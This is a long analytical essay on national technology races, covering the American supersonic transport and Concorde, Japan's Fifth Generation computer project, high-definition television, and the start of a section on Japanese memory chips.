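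The race to build a supersonic airliner had a precedent in the first jet airliners. Britain's de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in service in the early 1950s, but three of them broke apart in the air from metal fatigue, and de Havilland had to redesign the aircraft. The Boeing 707, which began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1958, took the market that the Comet had opened. The economist George Eads later reminded Congress that it had faced the same request after the Second World War, when the British government was paying for the Comet and people wanted Congress to fund an American commercial aircraft to meet the threat. Britain gained very little from its lead of several years in jet airliners. This does not show that governments can leave everything to the market, since the Air Force had bought a tanker that Boeing developed from the same prototype as the 707.

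The best argument for haste came from inside the programme, in Hackney's *The Supersonic Transport as an Instrument of National Power* (1966). Hackney, an Air Force officer who had spent four years in the FAA's SST office, called timing "the critical factor". He argued that if the American aircraft were delayed, airlines that could not wait would buy Concordes, so the American manufacturer would sell fewer aircraft and have to spread its development costs over a shorter production run. The price would rise, more airlines would turn to Concorde, and the programme would end as an expensive "white elephant". This can happen in any industry with high fixed costs, but here it depended on airlines buying the early aircraft in quantity. Hackney cited the size of the European investment, some $400 million each from the British and French governments, as a reason to think that Concorde was a serious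 competitor. The investment showed the governments' determination but was little evidence of what airlines would buy.

Black, Osborne and Hackney disagreed about which supersonic aircraft would win, but they all assumed the winner would be supersonic. Airlines wanted a cheaper way to carry more people across oceans, and the race claim left out a *rival path*, another technology that could deliver the same benefit. Some officials saw this alternative. In 1964 President Johnson's advisory committee, led by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, concluded that an SST would have to fly at costs close to those of *future* subsonic aircraft, and asked the Commerce Department to compare it with "advanced subsonic transports". McNamara told the committee's first meeting that he had no confidence the designs would ever lead to a profitable aircraft.

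### The rise and fall of the Concorde threat

Horwitch used the minutes of McNamara's committee to follow American opinion of Concorde from year to year. The alarm of 1962 and 1963 had faded by the end of 1964. Concorde was behind schedule, its costs were rising, and Britain's new Labour government was reconsidering its part in the project. In March 1965, John McCone, the director of the CIA, told the committee to be very skeptical of the Anglo-French forecasts.

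Alarm about Concorde returned in the second half of 1965, after two Air Force generals, William McKee and Jewell Maxwell, had taken over the FAA and its SST programme. Their staff told the committee that the United States must assume Concorde would succeed, and circulated a summary that reported "no problems" with the aircraft's systems and design. In November the committee warned Johnson that Concorde could "prove to be a serious competitive threat". By the following spring the CIA was reporting trouble with Concorde's engines, and the alarm had faded again. McNamara told the FAA to report anything it was doing differently because of Concorde. In December 1966 he said that the country was "unduly concerned".

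The facts justified some of the change in opinion. Concorde was closer to its schedule in late 1965 than it had been a year before, and its designers had extended its range. But the bad news about seat-mile costs and noise was available throughout, and the FAA did the most to change opinion, by choosing which facts to show the committee. Horwitch concludes that the Concorde threat was never convincing enough to speed up the American programme. Instead, supporters used the threat to defend the SST against criticism of its cost and noise, arguing that America would otherwise lose to Europe. Horwitch thinks the programme might have collapsed well before 1971 without that argument.

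The committee's sceptics were right about Concorde but too optimistic about the American SST. McNamara predicted in May 1965 that it would be "far more successful commercially than the Concorde". Enke's staff thought the American aircraft had great potential for growth and Concorde almost none. Even among people who studied the figures closely, doubts about the rival's aircraft did not automatically lead to doubts about the goal of building a supersonic airliner.

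### The sonic boom

The sonic boom ruled out most of the routes on which an SST might have made money. An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure changes it makes in the air, and these pile up into shock waves. On the way to the ground the shock waves merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a crack or a sound like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft throughout its supersonic flight, along a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure a boom by its *overpressure*, the rise in air pressure above normal, in pounds per square foot (psf). The rise is tiny compared with normal air pressure, about 2,100 psf, but almost instantaneous.

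Kennedy's 1963 proposal limited sonic booms to 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf) at cruising speed and 2 psf during acceleration. It described 1 psf as acceptable to the public, predicted "some scattered public reaction" at 1.5 psf, and likened booms of 2.5 psf to thunder or a nearby explosion.

In 1964 the FAA tested those guesses on Oklahoma City. For five months aircraft exposed its 300,000 people to eight booms a day, roughly 1,200 in all, with an average overpressure of 1.3 psf, within the limit Kennedy had set. Of the residents polled, 73 per cent thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. If the poll was representative, some 80,000 people in the city thought they could not. More than 15,000 people filed complaints, almost 5,000 claimed for broken glass and plaster, and the government paid out $218,000. An earlier study with Air Force bombers over St Louis had found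 booms of 2.6 psf too weak to crack sound plaster or good glass, but people there had disliked the booms too.

The FAA learned little from the Oklahoma City tests. General Maxwell said in 1968 that people would come to accept sonic booms as they had other unpleasant effects of transport, and the agency kept basing many market forecasts on supersonic flights over land. Enke's group had found that Concorde offered little competition to an American SST if both could fly anywhere. But if booms confined them to some routes, the market might be too small to support the larger American aircraft.

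### Weight, fuel and the cost of a seat

Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a "swing wing" that would extend for take-off and landing and fold back for cruising. A wing that works well at supersonic speed works badly at low speed, so a supersonic aircraft with fixed wings needs longer runways and more powerful, noisier engines. The machinery to hold and turn the moving wings proved too heavy, and in 1968 Boeing went back to a fixed wing.

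The FAA then chose a larger aircraft with a louder boom, rather than accept a less economical one of the original size or cancel the project. Kennedy's proposal had called for an aircraft weighing 350,000 pounds, but the design reached 750,000, as much as a Boeing 747. The expected boom grew to 2 psf at cruising speed and 3.5 psf during acceleration. An administration official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The plan was self-defeating, because the larger aircraft had the greatest need for overland routes and its stronger boom made them even less likely.

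Speed also made the engineering harder. Concorde flew slowly enough for an aluminium skin, but the Boeing supersonic transport (SST) was planned to fly at Mach 2.7, which would have heated its surface so much that it needed titanium, a metal that costs more and is harder to shape. The US government also chose a powerful General Electric engine over a quieter one from Pratt & Whitney. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a review of the programme for President Richard Nixon, told Congress that one SST would make as much noise at the airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

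Airlines compare aircraft by cost per seat-mile, the cost of a flight divided by the number of seats and the distance. Fuel is a large part of that cost. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked at the Department of Transportation, calculated that a 300-seat SST would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat-mile, about twice as much as a 747. On a 3,500-mile Atlantic crossing, it would burn nearly 350,000 pounds, roughly what Kennedy had wanted the entire loaded aircraft to weigh. Concorde, with about 100 seats, burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as the 747. But as Enke's group noticed in 1965, its small size made a whole flight cost less than on a larger aircraft, so it suited routes with few passengers.

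Supporters preferred another measure. The Department of Transportation multiplied cruising speed by the number of seats, called the result "productivity", and told Congress that the SST would be twice as productive as a 747. The formula left out fuel, cargo and time on the ground. Suppose a subsonic jet takes seven hours to cross the Atlantic and an SST takes three, and each needs two hours to unload, refuel and load again. The SST flies more than twice as fast but completes only 1.8 times as many crossings. Speed, the measure used in the race, was easy to state and did favour the SST, but an airline could learn very little about profit from it.

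### What decided the matter

The Boeing 747, a wide-body jet with two aisles, replaced the 707 on busy ocean routes. Boeing had begun it partly as a stopgap until supersonic aircraft arrived. It entered service in 1970 with room for up to 452 passengers and flew no faster than its predecessors, but it lowered the cost per seat. In 1973, Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines that had worried most about Concorde, dropped their options to buy it because they did not believe they could sell enough tickets to cover its costs.

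Concorde was already too expensive to run before the oil shock that writers often blame for its failure. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options at the end of January 1973, about nine months before the oil embargo. High fuel prices then hurt the aircraft further, because it burned so much fuel, and frightened off the remaining buyers. Noise rules removed whatever chance remained. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States without special permission, which confined Concorde to ocean crossings, and its noisy engines restricted its night-time operations in New York. Concorde did halve the flying time between New York and London, and the National Archives article reports that British Airways made money on its flights. Air France could not make a profit. Neither airline's fares had to repay the development costs, which the governments had written off.

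The economic case against the SST was overwhelming before Congress noticed it. Nixon commissioned two reviews in early 1969. One, by officials from several departments, found that the European threat was not materialising and that the sonic boom would be intolerable to a very high percentage of people who heard it. The other, by Garwin's panel, recommended ending the programme. Nixon went ahead anyway that September, saying he wanted the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport. His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential.

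Opponents outside government campaigned against the project. William Shurcliff, a physicist who ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom mostly from his home, sent newspapers maps of the areas that sonic booms would regularly hit. Moss organised a coalition that persuaded 15 leading economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the project. When the Transportation Department sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontracts that the member's state would receive, Eads drew a map showing that nearly all states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

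The House passed the SST appropriation by 176 votes to 172 in 1970, and the Senate rejected it that December. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to stop all funding, and the Senate refused by 51 to 46 to restore it. In May the Senate rejected an attempt to revive the program by 58 to 37. Noise had made the SST a national issue, but *The Supersonic Transport* and Invention & Technology agree that money was the main factor in the final votes. Congress had a tight budget and was paying for the Vietnam War, and experts had told it that the aircraft was premature and might never make money.

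Those who lost the vote predicted disaster. Senator Barry Goldwater said that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airframes. Ten years later Boeing was still the world's leading maker of airliners. The cancellation cost about 13,000 jobs, far fewer than the 50,000 in Halaby's memorandum, and it came during a recession in which Boeing alone had already laid off 66,000 people in two years. Halaby, who went on to run Pan Am, eventually changed his mind and said the SST would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned".

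### Did Concorde help to create Airbus?

Defenders of Concorde argue that the project taught Europeans to build aircraft together and so led to Airbus, the European manufacturer that later overtook Boeing in deliveries. Invention & Technology calls Concorde an "incubator for Airbus", and the National Archives article says that it pointed the way. Concorde's sales figures cannot settle whether the defenders are right, but if they are, Europe did benefit from the race, through Airbus.

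Neither gives evidence for the link between Concorde and Airbus, and the dates only partly fit it. France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop the first Airbus, the A300, in 1967, before Concorde had flown. The British government withdrew in 1969, the year of Concorde's first flight, and when Airbus became a company in December 1970 its partners were French and German. West Germany had no part in Concorde, and Britain, which did, became a full partner in Airbus only in 1979. France and West Germany had also worked together since 1959 on a military transport aircraft, the Transall, so Concorde was not the only earlier project from which the Airbus partners could have learned to cooperate.

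The argument is stronger for France. Sud Aviation, the French partner in Concorde, also led the French work on the A300, and both aircraft were assembled in Toulouse. Engineers and factories with experience of fitting together parts from two countries were surely useful to Airbus. But Enke reported from London in 1966 that the British were the "reluctant partner", staying in the project for fear of a French veto on their entry to the Common Market. The CIA also described serious disagreements over the aircraft's size and schedule. This suggests Europeans may have learned as much from Concorde about the dangers of joint projects as about their benefits.

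Concorde probably helped Airbus modestly in France, but nothing shows that Airbus needed it. The A300 was almost the opposite of Concorde, a subsonic wide-body jet with two engines, built for cheap seats on busy routes.

### The return of supersonic projects

Supersonic airliners are attracting investment again, and talk of a race has returned. In June 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", which told the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim. Its sponsor, Congressman Troy Nehls, said it would keep the United States from falling "behind our foreign adversaries in aviation innovation" (Office of Congressman Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026). A Senate committee sent its own version to the floor that summer (AviationPros, *Boom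 Supersonic friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*).

The ban has not yet been lifted. In June, the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed replacing it with a limit on the boom that would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the overpressure at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 psf. That is about a twelfth of the average boom in the Oklahoma City test and an eighteenth of what the Boeing 2707 would have produced at cruising speed. Public comments closed on 17 August, and later that month the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described the ban as in force and the rule as pending. The executive order sets a deadline of June 2027 for final noise standards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, and rules on take-off and landing noise may follow separately.

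Engineers now have two ways to meet such a limit. One is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge into a sharp boom. Rowe (2026), in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, reports that NASA is testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump". The other, called Mach cutoff, relies on sound travelling faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise, which bends shock waves upwards. If the aircraft flies only a little faster than Mach 1, the waves turn back before they reach the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic has achieved this with its XB-1 test aircraft, as BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) notes. The method works only at speeds well below Concorde's Mach 2.

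Boom's planned airliner, the Overture, would fly at Mach 1.7, which is too fast for Mach cutoff, so it could still fly at full speed only over the ocean. The XB-1 first exceeded Mach 1 in January 2025. United Airlines has agreed to buy 15 Overtures if they meet its requirements and has an option on 35 more, a commitment similar to those airlines made to Concorde in the 1960s. In October 2026 United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said that the Overture's 2029 target was "not going to happen" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

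On 21 November 2026 Boom ran the core of its new engine for the first time. The company will use the same core in a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026). Boom plans to deliver the first turbine in mid-2027, years before any airline could receive an Overture.

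## Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1981 to 1995

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held an international conference for researchers and announced a ten-year project to develop a new kind of computer that would reason, understand speech and pictures, and converse in ordinary language. MITI called these machines the Fifth Generation. Within three years American, British and European authorities had set up their own programmes, partly in response. The Japanese project ended in 1993, and a two-year follow-up ended in 1995. Its engineers had built the fast machines they had planned, but almost nobody outside research laboratories wanted them.

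### A computer built for reasoning

Computer makers counted generations by the parts inside the machine: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips that held more and more circuits. The fifth generation would instead change the design. Almost every computer of the time had one processor that carried out instructions one at a time, a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann. *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), published by JIPDEC, the centre that ran MITI's planning study, describes more than a hundred committee meetings between 1979 and 1981 on what should replace it. The planners believed that Japan had caught up with foreign computer technology, and they now wanted a project that took scientific risks and gave the rest of the world something original.

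The committees settled on *logic programming*. The programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps that the programmer would have to write out in an ordinary program. Suppose a logic program contains the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Clara's. It also contains the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Clara's grandparent, the computer finds that Ben is Clara's parent, then that Anna is Ben's, and answers "Anna". Each application of a rule is a logical inference. The best-known logic programming language, Prolog, came out of research in France and Britain.

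Logic programs seemed to suit parallel machines, because when several rules might answer a question, different processors can try them at the same time. According to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), the planners wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. Inferences per second became the project's measure in the race. Warren recalls in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that Prolog systems of the time managed 40,000 at best, so even the lower target required a 2,500-fold speed-up.

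MITI wanted the fast machines for what it called "knowledge information processing". Programs would hold large stores of expert knowledge and draw conclusions from them, and people would talk to the computer instead of programming it. The closest existing technology was the *expert system*, a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists to a task such as diagnosing an infection.

In April 1982 MITI opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to carry out the project. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from one of the ministry's laboratories. He borrowed about 40 researchers, all under 35, from eight electronics companies and two national laboratories for three years at a time. The project eventually employed around 100 engineers (Ishikawa 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). JIPDEC gives the budget for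 each stage.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technology | 8.3 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 21.6 |
| Final | 1989–92 | Complete prototype and its evaluation | 24.3 |

MITI paid the whole budget of about 54 billion yen, or about $327 million at the exchange rates JIPDEC lists for each period. Ishikawa's figure of $417 million implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar throughout, although the dollar bought more than 200 yen when the project began. ICOT started with only 400 million yen in fiscal 1982, less than $2 million.

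### The alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book that presented the project as a race. Their main claims were that *knowledge engineering*, the craft of putting human expertise into programs, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would fall behind unless it organised a response. In *The fifth generation* (1984), a magazine version of the argument, they predicted that Japan's machines might give the country an "unequivocal advantage" over the rest of the world by the middle of the 1990s. Even partial success, they wrote, would "vault them into a position of distant leadership" in the information business.

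Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought the United States was still two or three years ahead. But they warned, in a line quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". This would be true only if American researchers had stopped making progress. Feigenbaum and McCorduck listed several options, from doing nothing to a joint venture with the Japanese, and strongly favoured a national laboratory for knowledge technology.

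Their description of the rival was less frightening than their conclusions. When they visited ICOT in August 1982, 40 researchers sat at long tables in one room. The only computers in sight were a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to an American DEC-20 elsewhere. Some of the staff came from companies that expected the project to become an international embarrassment and had lent their engineers only under pressure from MITI. The government had spoken of several hundred scientists and about $450 million in seed money, which industry would match or even double. ICOT never had a budget or staff on that scale.

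Feigenbaum stood to gain from the alarm. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. Weizenbaum expected the Japanese to build remarkable hardware, "but nothing radically in advance of American designs". He also noted that two founders of AI had written in 1958 that some machines could already think, learn and create.

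Much of the alarm rested on Japan's record in other industries. Japan had taken the lead in making cars and was winning the market for memory chips, so it was natural to suppose that MITI could do the same in AI. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a New Zealand newspaper article of May 1984, reported that early scepticism among Western computer experts had faded. Its example was Gordon Bell, the architect of a famous American minicomputer, who was alarmed by the Japanese plan.

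MITI's record in software was much worse. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, lists a series of embarrassing failures. Between 1966 and 1972, three computer makers and a bank tried to create a common programming language for incompatible machines, and failed completely. During the 1970s, a government agency spent 10 billion yen on 70 software packages, few of which suited more than one or two customers. In 1976, 17 companies began building an automated "software factory" with 7.5 billion yen. They designed tools for programs that ran in batches, but by the time they finished in 1981, programmers preferred to work interactively at terminals. One 1970s project, on recognising Japanese characters, did lead to products, including machines that read postal addresses. Someone who compared the Fifth Generation with these projects instead of with Toyota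 would still have expected it to struggle, and the comparison was possible at the time because most of the projects had ended by 1983.

### What the West spent in reply

The largest American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a programme that would cost about $600 million in its first five years, almost twice what MITI spent on ICOT in eleven years. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, while ICOT's budgets for those years came to about $80 million in total.

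DARPA promised computers with "human-like" abilities to plan, reason, see and understand speech, and picked three military uses to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help a commander run a battle around an aircraft carrier. The plan's executive summary argued from military need and did not mention Japan. DARPA described a radar that lost track of four aircraft when they split up in a way its designers had not foreseen. Experts at home took several days to rewrite the software and fly it to the front. However, according to a June 1992 New York Times story that appears in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the Pentagon started the programme partly to meet the Japanese challenge.

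Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that even veterans of the DARPA programme of that name disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements, although most thought it had made a historic contribution. DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew the funding. A new office director feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one.

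American companies also formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas, under Admiral Bobby Inman, and paid for its research themselves. Britain set up the Alvey programme, with about £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry over five years. The European Community's ESPRIT programme, a response to American competition as much as Japanese, planned to spend about 1.5 billion European currency units in its first phase, half of it from the companies taking part. Warren, who worked in Britain, listed Alvey and MCC among the developments that the perceived "threat" had stimulated, whereas he said Fuchi's scientific ideas had inspired the founders of research institutes in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe.

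### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s and worked in the same Stanford department as Feigenbaum. In 1983 he reviewed the book for the magazine *Reason*. He had also visited ICOT, so he had much the same evidence as Feigenbaum and McCorduck.

McCarthy called building parallel computers for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would succeed at it. He was much more doubtful that anyone could make intelligent processing of knowledge the main use of computers within ten years. MITI had not defined how intelligent the machines would be or what people would do with them. Some of the goals required "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance".

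The most important of these was common sense, the everyday knowledge that tells a person that a dropped glass will probably break. McCarthy, who worked in this field himself, asked at ICOT who was working on it and was told "no-one". He doubted that the subject suited engineers on three-year loans from computer companies. He also pointed out that ICOT's staff of 40 was a tiny part of Japan's computer effort, although the plan was for it to grow.

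McCarthy attributed the alarm largely to the mood in the West. Industrial productivity had stagnated, Japan had overtaken the United States in cars, and journalists who had tired of the energy crisis were ready for something else to worry about. AI was also getting one of the bursts of publicity that he thought came about every seven years. Western computer scientists had used the Japanese project to spur on their colleagues and governments, writing as if the two countries were in "a battle to the death" that only one computer industry could survive. In the notes he kept with his draft, McCarthy wrote, "It isn't a struggle to the death."

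McCarthy wanted the United States to fund AI research, and objected mainly to organising it like the Apollo programme. Apollo's managers knew almost from the start how to reach the Moon, so they could push every task in the plan and cut everything else. In AI nobody knew which research would matter, so cutting whatever lay outside the plan would be disastrous. McCarthy proposed that researchers choose their own goals and compete for grants. He feared that a single government plan would go to the group with the best political skills, and noted that the integrated circuits of 1983 came from an approach the government had declined to support in 1960. He welcomed MCC because it gave basic computing research a source of money other than the federal government.

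McCarthy also had a stake in the matter, since academics like him would have benefited from grants for researchers' own ideas. This is a reason to be cautious about his advice on funding, but it hardly weakens his forecast of what ICOT would achieve.

### The verdicts of 1992

In June 1992 ICOT showed its results at a conference and asked foreign researchers to evaluate them at a workshop. Few of these researchers were neutral. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) described them as people who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and Shapiro (1992), whose programming language had influenced ICOT's, called them the "Logic Programming Mafia". He compared the workshop to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present, because speaker after speaker praised the project and urged the ministry to extend it. Because the evaluators were friendly to the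 project, their criticism deserves more weight than their praise.

The engineers had met their main target. Warren reported that the parallel machine exceeded 100 million inferences per second, and ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* called it and its operating system the fastest symbol-processing machine. As Warren acknowledged, an inference on this machine was worth a little less than one in Prolog, because the machine used a different language. Prolog tries the rules for a question in order and backs up when one fails, which makes the work hard to divide among processors. ICOT therefore moved to a new language in which each rule begins with a condition called a guard. Once a rule's guard holds, the computer commits to that rule and drops the others. This suits parallel machines, but the language no longer searches through the alternatives by itself. Even so, Warren thought the machine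 was more than a thousand times faster than what had existed in 1981.

Shapiro agreed that ICOT had reached its technical goals. But he and other supporters had hoped that after ten years logic programming would have proved superior beyond doubt and commercial products would be well on their way. Neither had happened. The applications showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than others. He blamed this partly on lack of time, but mainly on ICOT's having developed the applications itself, in an artificial setting, when they should have come from people who needed them. Most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some said that investing so much in it had been a mistake. They also agreed that the software had less influence because it ran only on ICOT's own machines.

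On 5 June, The New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" after spending $400 million without producing the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The project's approach had looked wise in 1982, but by 1992 the industry was moving in a different direction. Fuchi told the paper that critics who had first called the project reckless now complained that it had missed its grand goals.

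The paper treated MITI's offer to give the software away, even to foreigners, as a sign that it had lost its value. Shapiro pointed out that MITI had promised from the start to share the results internationally, partly to refute the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas. Both readings can be right, since the companies would probably have resisted giving away commercially valuable software.

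Warren's criticisms are close to what McCarthy had written nine years earlier. Warren thought MITI had organised basic research like industrial development, fixing stages, milestones and hardware deliverables in advance, and that this had prevented ICOT from changing direction. He also listed the three-year assignments as a handicap. McCarthy was therefore right about the machine, the schedule and the staff, so by the test of dissent, the right answer was available in 1983. However, McCarthy did not foresee that ordinary computers would make ICOT's machines obsolete, and the outcome does not show whether open competition for grants would have worked better, as he believed.

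The project had lasting benefits, though not the ones that had worried Americans. Tick (1992), who worked at ICOT for a year, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that it had succeeded in training a generation of computer scientists, which few outside observers had been able to judge. Engineers from rival companies worked side by side, used electronic mail, published abroad and earned an unusual number of doctorates. A favourable retrospective in *Tokyo Weekender* counts 382 patents and 100 free software packages. The two-year follow-up project adapted the software to ordinary Unix machines, and JIPDEC promoted it until early 1999. The *FGCS Digital Archive* still offers it for download, with a warning that some of the programs no longer run on current computers.

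### Why ordinary processors won

ICOT's engineers designed processors specifically for logic programs. These were faster than ordinary processors at that task, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that the advantage did not last. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had themselves written that information technology doubled in power every two years. Suppose designers start work on a special processor that will run logic programs eight times as fast as the ordinary processors of that day. At that rate, ordinary processors will catch up after three doublings, or six years. If the special processor takes four years to design and build, its buyers will have an advantage for only two. Bibel (1992) wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that by the time a specialised machine was ready, general-purpose ones had become fast enough to make up for being unspecialised.

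Cost also favored mass-market processors. Designing a processor costs about as much whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so a $50 million design would add $50,000 to the price of each processor in a run of a thousand but only $50 in a run of a million. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, added that income from a mass-market processor pays for improving it, even on tasks that suit it badly, until it can compete with specialized ones. He noted that interest in processors built for a single language had also faded among users of LISP, the language most American AI researchers preferred.

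ICOT's first special workstation only matched what good software could do on standard hardware. Its designers aimed for the speed of Prolog on a DEC-20, a large general-purpose computer, and reached about 35,000 inferences per second, a fair achievement for a machine meant for one person. The next model was about ten times as fast, but part of the gain came from a better compiler, the program that translates a language into machine instructions, and ordinary computers benefit from better compilers too.

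Tick reported criticism that ICOT had naively tried to leapfrog a new family of microprocessors with simple instructions, which got faster every year. Building the special machines gave Japanese manufacturers some experience in designing processors, but he thought they could probably have gained it from a more conventional project. Fuchi had predicted in an interview with Creative Computing (1984) that the project's real impact would be on personal computers. He was right that personal computers would matter, but his institute wrote its main software for machines that few people could buy.

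Bibel still expected specialised machines to win in the end, and he was partly right. Most AI now runs on chips that do many calculations at once. But these chips grew out of graphics processors, and the mass market for video games paid for their early development, which fits Stickel's argument.

### Was the goal right and the method wrong?

Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, defended the plan itself. He argued that MITI had no real alternative to logic in 1982, because neural networks were then "a good seven years away". A *neural network* is a program that learns from examples, by adjusting many numerical settings, instead of following rules written by a person. After reading the documents for MITI's next project, Real World Computing, Treleaven wrote that replacing every reference to logic in the Fifth Generation plan with neural networks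 would give almost the same plan as the new one.

His defence looks stronger today than it did in 1992. Neural networks became good at recognising speech and images during the 2010s, and by the 2020s people could hold long conversations with them, have them translate, and ask them for expert advice. That is most of what MITI promised for the 1990s. The sceptics who thought the goal was unreachable were wrong. In 1983 Weizenbaum had called the ambition to match the whole range of the human mind as absurd as it had been in 1958. McCarthy's doubts held up better because they were about the timing.

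Feigenbaum and McCorduck alarmed Western governments by claiming that Japan might have its advantage by the mid-1990s, and they urged the United States to join the race at once. The abilities they described took two to three decades longer than that. The choice of method was as much of a problem as the date. The hard part of building an expert system was getting the knowledge into it, and a machine that applied rules a thousand times faster would still need people to write them. JIPDEC reported that expert systems had become popular with Japanese companies, but that people doubted they could spread much further because nobody had worked out good ways to develop them. Inferences per second measured the part of the problem that engineers already knew how to solve. The race claim also left out neural networks, the rival approach.

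Treleaven's point that the plan reads equally well with logic or with neural networks can also count against it. If the point is right, the plan gave little guidance on how to reach its goal, and a government that followed it would still have had to guess the method. Switching to neural networks did not correct the timing either, since Real World Computing began about twenty years before they were ready for everyday use. And if nobody in 1982 could have known which method would work, that is a reason to support many approaches, as McCarthy advised, rather than commit a national project to one.

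The race claim was also wrong about who would benefit. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had said that partial success would be enough to put Japan far ahead. ICOT partly succeeded, but Japan did not come to lead the world's computer industry. American companies dominated the personal computers and software of the 1990s, and Japan's early start gave it no lead in neural networks either. In 1992 Stickel judged that ICOT had not solved "the AI problem", but neither had anyone else, so no programme had won the race.

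### High-definition television

The New York Times reporter who covered the project's end saw a similar threat to Japan's lead in high-definition television (HDTV), which shows roughly twice as many lines as an ordinary set. Japanese engineers, led by the public broadcaster NHK, had worked on HDTV for two decades. As their system was coming to market in 1992, some engineers believed that a shift to digital television would make it obsolete.

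American industry had been alarmed about HDTV for several years. In 1989 the American Electronics Association, a trade group, asked for about $1.35 billion in federal grants, loans and loan guarantees. Supporters argued that HDTV sets would need so many advanced chips that whoever made the sets would also gain in semiconductors and computers. The administration of George H. W. Bush declined the request.

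NHK's system was analogue, meaning the broadcast signal varied continuously with the picture's brightness and colour. A sharper picture sent this way takes up more of the airwaves than an ordinary American channel provides, so NHK broadcast it by satellite. In 1990 an American company, General Instrument, proposed an all-digital system. The broadcaster would turn the picture into numbers, and a chip would leave out whatever could be predicted from the previous frame, so a high-definition picture would fit into an ordinary channel. American regulators approved a digital standard in 1996. Japan had started regular analogue high-definition broadcasts in 1991 and later replaced them with digital ones.

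As with the Comet, the first system in service was not the one that lasted. But a better standard did not bring the United States the manufacturing the trade group had wanted. Zenith, the last large American maker of television sets, had helped develop the digital standard, but it sold a controlling stake to LG of South Korea in 1995. Asian companies, including several from Japan, later made most of the digital sets Americans bought.

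## Memory chips and clean energy: two alarms with real stakes

American warnings about Japanese memory chips in the 1980s and about Chinese clean energy in 2010 can be compared with the false alarms, because these rivals were real and already winning part of the market.

### How Japan took the memory market

A computer holds the data it is working on in chips called dynamic random access memory, or DRAM. DRAM chips from different companies are interchangeable, so buyers choose by price and reliability. In the 1970s and 1980s, a new generation with four times the capacity arrived about every three years. Companies had to pay for research and new equipment before each generation went on sale, and then had only a few years to earn the money back.

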